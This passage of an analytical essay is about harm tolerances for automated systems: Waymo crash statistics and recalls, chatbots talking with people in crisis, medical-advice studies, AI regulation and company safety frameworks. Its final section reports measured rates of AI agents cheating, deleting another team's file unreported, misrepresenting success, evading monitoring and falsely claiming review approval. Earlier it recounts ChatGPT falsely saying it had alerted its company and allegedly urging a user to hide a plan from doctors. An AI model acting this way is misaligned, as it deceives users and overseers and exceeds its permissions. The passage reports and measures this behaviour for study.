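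The mix of crash types also differs between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Rear-end collisions make up about 17 percent of the injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmark but almost half of those involving its cars, though they are still 48 percent less frequent per mile than for human drivers. In the IIHS study, Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often, so the remaining danger comes largely from the drivers behind them.

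Total harm also depends on how many miles are driven. If a robotaxi has 18 percent of the human injury rate, it reduces injuries as long as more than 18 percent of its miles, including those driven empty, replace miles that someone would have driven. The present service almost certainly passes this test, since many of its passengers would otherwise have taken a car with a human driver. A robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride may add risk. Waymo uses the wrong test when it argues that its service could increase the number of crashes only if it raised total driving by more than 80 percent.

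### One fault in 4,488 cars

A software fault can cause every Waymo running that software to make the same mistake, whereas a bad human driver endangers people in only one place at a time. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo filed the first because its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. It had no remedy yet except keeping its cars off freeways.

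The second recall came after a collision in which a Waymo followed a police officer's traffic directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. No authority could retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly, so shared software can also be a great advantage.

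The advantage depends on the fix working. Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall in June, after its cars drove into closed work zones more than a dozen times. Waymo resumed freeway rides later that year, and its cars began entering closed work zones again. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's complaint that the latest incident came "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions".

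A second example is Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo reported that by 17 November 2025 it had finished installing software to prevent this. A year later NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had failed, because most of the known violations had happened after that date. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* puts the number of vehicles under investigation at 2,895. The later violations show that the update did not fully work, but it could still have made each mile safer, because Waymo drove far more in the year after the update than before it.

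Software updates also complicate the statistics, because Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software, some no longer in use. A new version could be better or worse than the last, and the average would take months to show it. Koopman's calculation depends on the favourable assumption that no update introduces a new defect. Waymo tests each version before release and has to rely on those tests until the new version has its own driving record.

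California's regulators withdrew Waymo's permission to drive on freeways, where its cars kept entering closed lanes, but left its city service alone. They acted without waiting for a harm rate. They had at most eleven incidents from the autumn, no injuries, and no benchmark for how often human drivers enter closed lanes. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The department has not specified how many failures per million miles it would tolerate.

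## Chatbots that talk to people in crisis and give medical advice

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure meant about 1.2 million people, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*. By September 2026 OpenAI was claiming over a billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment by the American child-safety group Common Sense Media. If the share with signs of suicidal planning or intent has not changed, it now amounts to at least 1.5 million people a week.

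### Why the figure measures need

These are counts of people in distress, many of whom would have been suicidal even if ChatGPT had never existed. Estimating harm from these counts requires knowing how often the chatbot answers badly and how much difference its answers make.

Suppose a million people in crisis talk to a chatbot and 2 percent of them get a bad answer. If a bad answer raises a person's chance of dying by 1 in 2,000, those 20,000 answers cause ten deaths. If a good answer lowers the chance by 1 in 50,000, the other 980,000 answers prevent about 20 deaths, and the chatbot saves lives overall. But if a good answer lowers the chance by only 1 in 200,000, those answers prevent about five deaths, and the chatbot causes more deaths than it prevents. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

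OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of undesirable responses about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent, but it gave no starting rate for ordinary use. The rate could have fallen from 20 percent to 7 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, 91 percent of the updated model's responses were acceptable, up from 77 percent. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the 9 percent failure rate doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. For a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported a 39 percent relative improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases.

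There is no agreed human benchmark for these chatbots. A chatbot's answer could be compared with that of a therapist, a hotline volunteer or a worried friend, and experts disagree about what a good answer is. Clinicians who judged responses to people in distress for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Outcomes are even harder to observe. A car crash leaves a wreck and often a police report, but a chatbot company doesn't see what happens to a user after the conversation, and a coroner investigating a death usually doesn't see the conversation. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

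For a long time OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Complaints from users did not make up for this. In May 2025 ChatGPT spent weeks persuading a user named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* and found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it falsely told him that it had alerted the company. He then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him.

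### The NOHARM study

Medical advice is easier to grade, since specialists often agree about what a patient needs. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a Stanford specialist for advice. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take in these cases, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it severe.

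One patient with advanced melanoma had reacted dangerously to an infusion of a cancer drug but wanted to keep taking it. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, suggested going ahead with a slower infusion after giving her other drugs to dampen the reaction.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools, which search medical sources before they answer. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. For comparison, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases.

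The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and a competent doctor reading the answer might have filled these gaps without noticing them.

The comparison with doctors used a different measure. Wu and colleagues had 101 American generalist physicians write plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. They scored each plan on a combination of precision, the share of its recommendations that were appropriate, and recall, the share of the appropriate actions that it included, with more weight on actions where an error could do more harm:

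score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A plan that contains only good advice but leaves out half of what the patient needed has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for a score of 0.67. Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but lower than many of the AI systems on their own. When physicians used the chatbot, they exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it and often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

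The study therefore gives a human benchmark for the quality of a plan, but not for the rate of severe errors. A regulator would still need to know how often family doctors make severe errors before it could require a chatbot to make them no more often.

### Potential harm and harm to patients

Wu and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as real-world event rates. A system with potentially severe errors in 10 percent of their cases does not severely harm 10 percent of the people who consult it. The errors are in written plans that nobody carried out, and the cases were difficult enough for a doctor to ask for help. Most people ask a chatbot about simpler problems.

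Patients are also less able than doctors to notice that something is missing, and they may describe their symptoms badly. An earlier study by Draelos and colleagues, cited in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), put 222 patient questions to four models, including GPT-4o. Between 5 and 13 percent of the answers were unsafe. Those models are now old, and an unsafe answer can cause harm only if someone acts on it.

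### Lawsuits over deaths

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died in 2026. On 27 October her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. *31岁工程师听信ChatGPT减药建议后死亡，AI风险再受拷问* (Lü, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes their complaint. They allege that Wan worried about how her medication might affect her job search and asked ChatGPT how to reduce it. They also allege that ChatGPT kept reassuring her when she reported feeling unwell and encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctors.

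Wan's daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, went from 400 milligrams to zero, according to the complaint as reported in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Her parents accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The medical examiner attributed the death to epilepsy, and the level of the drug in Wan's body was about a fifth of the lowest effective concentration. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the model was an early one and that newer ones are better at recognising urgent situations.

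No court has tested these claims. People with epilepsy can die suddenly even when they take their medication, though the low drug level makes the parents' account more plausible. A court may also have to consider whether Wan would have stopped the drug without ChatGPT's help.

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, claim that ChatGPT gave him specific advice on how to kill himself. OpenAI has since added parental controls and made crisis hotlines easier to reach. Other families have accused Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, of contributing to several teenagers' suicides and encouraging violence against relatives. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026).

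Lawsuits can establish what happened in one case, and a transcript from someone's last days may be damning evidence of what the chatbot told them, but counting lawsuits doesn't give a harm rate. Families can sue only if they find the conversation, so some harm will never reach a court. On the other hand, if more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning, some will die soon after using it even if it has no effect on anyone.

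### People with no other access to care

The best argument in NOHARM for letting people use these systems is that even the worst model had potentially severe errors in fewer cases than doing nothing did. Wu and colleagues point out that specialists are hard to reach in many areas. When a patient faces a six-month wait and their doctor is unsure what to do, the real alternative to using a model may be close to doing nothing.

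This comparison is wrong for someone who could see a good doctor tomorrow. The same chatbot can make one user safer and another less safe, depending on what each would have done otherwise. Wan's parents say she had doctors and hid the plan from them.

People may also tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* cites a 2025 survey in which 33 percent of teenagers who used AI companions had at least once chosen one over a person for a serious conversation. The replies are often sensible. When testers from Common Sense Media posed as a 13-year-old girl with an eating disorder, ChatGPT refused to give her a minimum number of calories. It identified a fluttering heartbeat and near-fainting as signs of danger, and told her to talk to her mother and see a paediatrician. A girl who would never raise the subject with an adult might not get that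 advice anywhere else.

Good advice does not prove that anyone's health improved. Wu and colleagues graded plans on paper and Common Sense Media used fictional teenagers, so neither measured what happened to real people. The evidence of benefit and the evidence of harm both have this weakness.

### The screening problem

To protect users in crisis, a company first has to find them among everybody else. Suppose it checks a million conversations, of which 1,000 are dangerous. It could set its detector to be sensitive or strict, with these invented results:

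| | Sensitive | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations flagged | 990 | 800 |
| Dangerous conversations missed | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 9% | 44% |

The sensitive detector misses only 1 percent of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. But there are 999 harmless conversations for every dangerous one, so ten out of eleven flags are false alarms. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

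Real detectors can do worse than the sensitive one in the invented example. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, has reported that its system for spotting misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks, catches 78 percent of potentially harmful conversations while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest (figures in Lü's article). In that example, a crisis detector with the same performance would be correct in about 7 percent of the conversations it flagged.

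With 100 million conversations a week, the sensitive detector would produce about 1.1 million flags. At five minutes per flag, checking them all would take almost 2,300 human reviewers working full time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

How much a false alarm harms the user depends on what the company does next. An unnecessary hotline number is a small nuisance, although people may stop reading such messages if they see too many. Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that its experts judged did not warrant a crisis resource, and 27 of the replies included one. Having a stranger read a private conversation is worse. A mistaken alert to a parent could expose a teenager's secrets, and a mistaken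 call to the police could be frightening or dangerous. Users who expect any of this may stop confiding in the chatbot, just as workers stop reporting injuries when they lose something by reporting them.

Even a correct alert can do harm. One of Common Sense Media's fictional teenagers was a suicidal 14-year-old whose father was abusive. She might have been in more danger if he had received the alert.

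A company should therefore set a different threshold for each kind of response. If *p* is the chance that a flagged conversation is really dangerous, *b* is the benefit of responding when it is, and *c* is the cost of responding when it is not, then a response is worthwhile when

*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

The benefit of showing a hotline number to someone in danger might be 100 times the harm of showing it to someone who isn't, so it is worth showing whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1 percent. The sensitive detector's flags easily meet that threshold, even with its many false alarms. If the benefit of alerting a parent is only five times the harm of a mistaken alert, the chance must exceed 17 percent, and only the strict detector's flags meet that threshold. The strict detector misses 200 of every 1,000 dangerous conversations, so a company that relies on it to send alerts has accepted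 that miss rate, even if it never wrote the number down.

OpenAI already handles suicide risk differently from threats to others. According to its *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to crisis lines, while a small team reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others and can ban their accounts.

### Which responses set a tolerance?

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis line. New York has a similar requirement. The California law does not limit how many people in crisis a chatbot may miss, but from July 2027 operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress, if the detector improves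 or if it raises more false alarms.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose a duty of care that would require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, test their products for those harms and publish the results. The group notes that no federal law specifically requires such tests, and argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments. A duty of care could cover failures that no protocol lists, such as a chatbot encouraging users to depend on it.

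Liability law tolerates whatever risk counts as reasonable, and a court may decide what that is only after someone has died. Published test results would help judges compare one company's record with another's. The threat of damages is also weaker when the defendant can't pay. Character.AI is bankrupt, and Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million.

An age limit works like a ban for one group, by ending its exposure. The GUARD Act, a bill that US senators introduced in October 2025, would keep minors away from AI companions. It would set the tolerated harm at zero for children but leave it undefined for adults, including Wan and Rottenberg. An age limit works only if the company knows who is a child. ChatGPT is supposed to estimate users' ages and move teenagers to a protected version. Common Sense Media's testers registered several accounts as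 19-year-olds and ran about 1,000 prompts over seven days on subjects such as middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the protected version, even when testers told it they were 13.

Common Sense Media comes closest to setting an explicit harm tolerance. In October 2026 it rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. It had tested ChatGPT before and after the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. The tests included 390 mental-health prompts, and psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource. For the most severe harms, ChatGPT had to provide one at least 95 percent of the time.

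| Share of responses to prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Any crisis resource, suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 88% |
| A crisis hotline, suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |

ChatGPT missed the threshold for suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and psychosis and mania. It did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in the tests, so its rating largely reflects what it left out. NOHARM found the same pattern in medical advice. A zero-harm target that covered only dangerous answers would not count most of these failures.

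The changes after the launch are weaker evidence than the overall level, because OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between the two rounds of tests and Common Sense Media did not measure how consistently its reviewers scored the answers.

The parental alerts did badly too. Testers held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts, for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. Common Sense Media found that some mental-health apps designed for teenagers did better, prompting a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. But in *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), the group rated one of the most popular apps of this kind an unacceptable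 risk as well.

A 95 percent threshold allows one miss in 20. If it applied to the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate, 60,000 a week could go without a referral. The threshold is useful because anyone can check it and argue for a different one, but no study has linked it to how many people come to harm. A chatbot could reach 100 percent by ending every message with a hotline number, so a limit on missed crises needs a matching limit on false alarms. The threshold also has no legal force, and OpenAI is free to refuse if Common Sense Media calls on it to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

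### Dependence and loneliness

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to detect than a suicidal crisis because it develops slowly and each conversation may be harmless. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI also counted some of them among the users in crisis. The figure depends on where OpenAI draws the line between enjoying a product and relying on it too much.

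OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied chatbot use in a four-week trial with 981 people, published in March 2025. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. Lonely people may have used it more, though, and four weeks is too short to show the effects of years of use. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts that the trial led safety researchers to suggest nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how severely some users had suffered.

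Break reminders now exist but are rare. Common Sense Media's testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when a teenager described a threatening stranger or an aggressive brother, but rarely when the teenager was attached to ChatGPT itself. When one tester mentioned being told by friends that they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

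Chatbots could make millions of people lonely without surveys detecting it. If they made 2 percent of a billion users lonely, that would be 20 million people, but a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points and could easily miss the change. A larger survey could detect it, but researchers would still have to separate the effect of chatbots from other causes of loneliness.

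Researchers are also losing comparison groups of people who don't use AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a survey in which 86 percent of American children aged 9 to 17 used or interacted with AI, and 24 percent did so daily. The few who never do will differ from the rest in their families, schools and income, so researchers will find it hard to tell which differences AI caused.

People could come to accept slow harms like these much as they accepted road deaths, as they grow to rely on the product and each generation takes the conditions it inherits as normal. A teenager who has always had a chatbot companion available may not think of the friendships they didn't form as a loss. Researchers could still record how lonely people are before a new feature reaches them, release it to randomly chosen groups at different times, and follow the groups for years. They would have to start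 before nearly everyone has the feature. OpenAI added break reminders only after some users had been severely affected, and loneliness may never produce a case dramatic enough to prompt a similar change.

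## Harm tolerances in AI law and company safety frameworks

Like California's chatbot law, most AI rules do not state how much harm they allow. The main ones are the EU's AI Act of 2024, a voluntary code of practice that goes with it, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves.

| Rules | What they tolerate | Unit | Who sets the limit |
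|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | Nothing | Uses of AI, such as social scoring | EU legislators |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | None given | The provider, in the first instance |
| EU code of practice | Risk that meets criteria set in advance | The developer's choice | The developer |
| NIST framework | Whatever the organisation decides and documents | The organisation's choice | The organisation |
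| Company frameworks | Dangerous abilities, if safeguards are in place | Mostly the model's abilities | The company |

### European and American rules

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned some uses of AI outright, including social scoring and building face-recognition databases by scraping photos from the internet. Like the Delaney Clause, these bans set a tolerance of zero, but they apply to practices instead of harms, so a regulator usually doesn't have to estimate how many people a practice hurts. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only where they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so someone still has to decide how much harm is significant.

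High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include software that screens job applicants and AI in medical devices. Their providers must reduce the residual risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no acceptable rate of harm. It requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the providers choose the numbers. One recruitment company could decide that its software may wrongly reject 1 percent of qualified applicants, and another could choose 5 percent. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

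Separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by following the code of practice. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk and to add a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after its assessment, capabilities that tests miss, and users who get around its safeguards. Developers may express the risk as ranges of probability and of damage in euros, but they may also call it "moderate", or describe it as unlikely with a high impact, even though two developers could use "unlikely" for probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

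NIST's framework is voluntary and leaves the tolerance to each organisation. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) adapt the framework for developers of large models and treat setting a tolerance as a minimum expectation. They quote NIST's advice that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" if a system presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, but the organisation still decides which risks are unacceptable. Britain's HSE, by contrast, publishes its own limits and asks companies to show that they have done enough to reduce the risk.

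California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. It is still unclear what would count as a violation. The law makes companies' promises more credible, but it also gives them a reason to promise less, because prosecutors can check a promise of "fewer than one failure in 10,000" much more easily than a promise of "appropriate safeguards".

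### How a capability threshold works

Company frameworks mostly limit abilities rather than harm. The company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests each new model for it, and adds safeguards if the model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model that reaches the High threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A model that reaches the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

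GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold, the company's highest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explains that with the right tools the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began to release it, at first only to businesses so that they could fix their vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Crossing the threshold changed the safeguards and slowed the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI's leaders must have judged the residual risk to be low enough, but "sufficiently minimized" does not specify how low it must be.

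An ability is only one of the things that determine how much harm people do with a model. As a rough guide,

successful attacks = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × share of those that succeed

The model's capability mainly affects the share of attacks that succeed after getting past the safeguards. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 3 percent get past the safeguards and a tenth of those succeed, there are three successful attacks. If the number of attempts rises tenfold, there are 30, even though the model is no more capable. Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for neglecting such outside factors. They add that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when they are not tied to a particular way harm could happen.

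Testers can measure how often attempts to break a model's safeguards succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, puts the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards against biological misuse at 2.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 24 attempts on the first model and 11 on the second. An attacker who gets a forbidden answer is still far from having a weapon, but a company could easily set a limit on this rate.

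### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 company frameworks and found no such limit in any of them. The study, conducted for the non-profit SaferAI, converted risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 criteria and scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion. A practice that the framework never mentions scores 0, one that it partly addresses with few details scores 25 percent, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

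Overall scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the strictness of the standard does not fully explain the low scores.

Companies scored even lower on setting a risk tolerance. Meta got 22 percent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, while almost all the others were below 10. Several companies do describe the harm they want to prevent. xAI wants to prevent misuse of its models that causes more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But no company combined the severity of a harm with the probability it would accept, and none documented how it had chosen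 its tolerance.

HSE's limit for major industrial sites is one accident that kills 50 or more people in 5,000 years. In 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations. The framework defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. This definition uses almost the same number of deaths as HSE's limit but doesn't include a frequency. OpenAI also keeps its older framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently.

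The scores have their own limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies had published, and they checked whether a commitment existed rather than its quality. A careful company with a short document would score badly. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Their scores for Anthropic are for a policy the company replaced in February 2026.

xAI's safety framework shows why publishing specific limits helps. A draft included capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, had already exceeded the draft thresholds in tests of cyber skills. Outsiders could notice this only because xAI had published the draft.

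### Marginal risk

Some frameworks let a company consider marginal risk, the risk that its model adds to what already exists. This is sensible for a single release, because if anyone can already download a model that writes convincing scam emails, withholding a similar one will prevent few scams.

Company frameworks can also allow weaker safeguards when a model would add little to existing risk. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival had developed equally dangerous abilities without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

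A chain of small increases can add up to a large one. Imagine that the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1 percent a year, and that ten developers release models one after another. Each model raises the risk by a tenth of whatever it was just before:

1% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6%

Every developer can truthfully report an increase of only 10 percent, even though the total risk has more than doubled. If they all had to measure from the original 1 percent, the second release would take the total above a 1.1 percent limit.

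A fixed baseline creates a different problem, because the first developer could use up the whole allowance unless somebody divided it among all developers. British aviation regulators divided one limit for Concorde equally among 100 assumed failure conditions. They had authority over the whole aircraft, but no AI company has authority over its competitors.

### Should the limits be numbers?

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose stating directly how much risk is too much. A company could specify, for example, that its model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a limit would give the company a reason to choose one capability threshold over another. Koessler and her colleagues think regulators should ultimately set these limits.

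Stelling and colleagues add that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards. Outsiders then find it hard to examine the tolerance or notice when the company relaxes it.

Researchers have since worked to produce the estimates that numerical limits require. Ziosi and colleagues describe one method that breaks an attack into steps, estimates how often each succeeds without AI, and then estimates how much AI changes that rate. A ransomware attack on a small business might require collecting email addresses, writing malicious software and sending a convincing message. If each step succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds 12.5 percent of the time. If AI raises each step's success rate to 60 percent, the whole attack succeeds 21.6 percent of the time. Researchers have used the method to build nine models of cyber risk.

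The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe well enough. When several estimates are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If each of three estimates could be twice or half the true value, the result could be eight times too high or too low. People can check ransomware estimates against many real attacks, but there is no such record for AI systems escaping human control. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 years without one. Aircraft makers avoid this problem by calculating from the known failure rates of components, but AI models have no comparable parts.

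Companies could instead ask experts to estimate the risk. But if one expert says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in a million, a model with a limit of 1 in 10,000 fails by the first estimate and passes by the second, and a company that wants to release it has a motive to believe the second expert. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a precise number can hide how uncertain people are.

Koessler and her colleagues largely accept this objection. They advise companies to use numerical risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, but to rely mainly on the thresholds when deciding what to release, at least until the risk estimates improve. This advice seems right for catastrophes, but it is not a reason to avoid numerical limits for harms that happen often enough to be counted.

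### How often AI agents misbehave

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, misbehave often enough to count. Gray Swan tested how often they cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The full range of results comes from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) and from Gray Swan itself:

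| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are far too large to be noise, and they show that a low rate is achievable, so a company that tolerates a rate of 50 percent can't argue that nobody knows how to do better. The lowest figure, 0.8 percent, is an average over 25 scenarios and could hide a much higher rate in one of them. A model that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would get the same score. For someone whose work resembled that scenario, the model would cheat much more often than the average suggests.

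Rates also depend heavily on the denominator. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Cheating therefore accounted for 37 percent of the passes but about 15 percent of all attempts. An earlier check by NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from the same benchmark. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and threatened them with automatic failure, they cheated much less often, but four of them sometimes cheated more.

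Agents may behave differently outside tests. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions for the research group Transluce. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of sessions (roughly 170) and made serious attempts to evade monitoring in a similar share. Some agents added code to the main version of a project without permission, and others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

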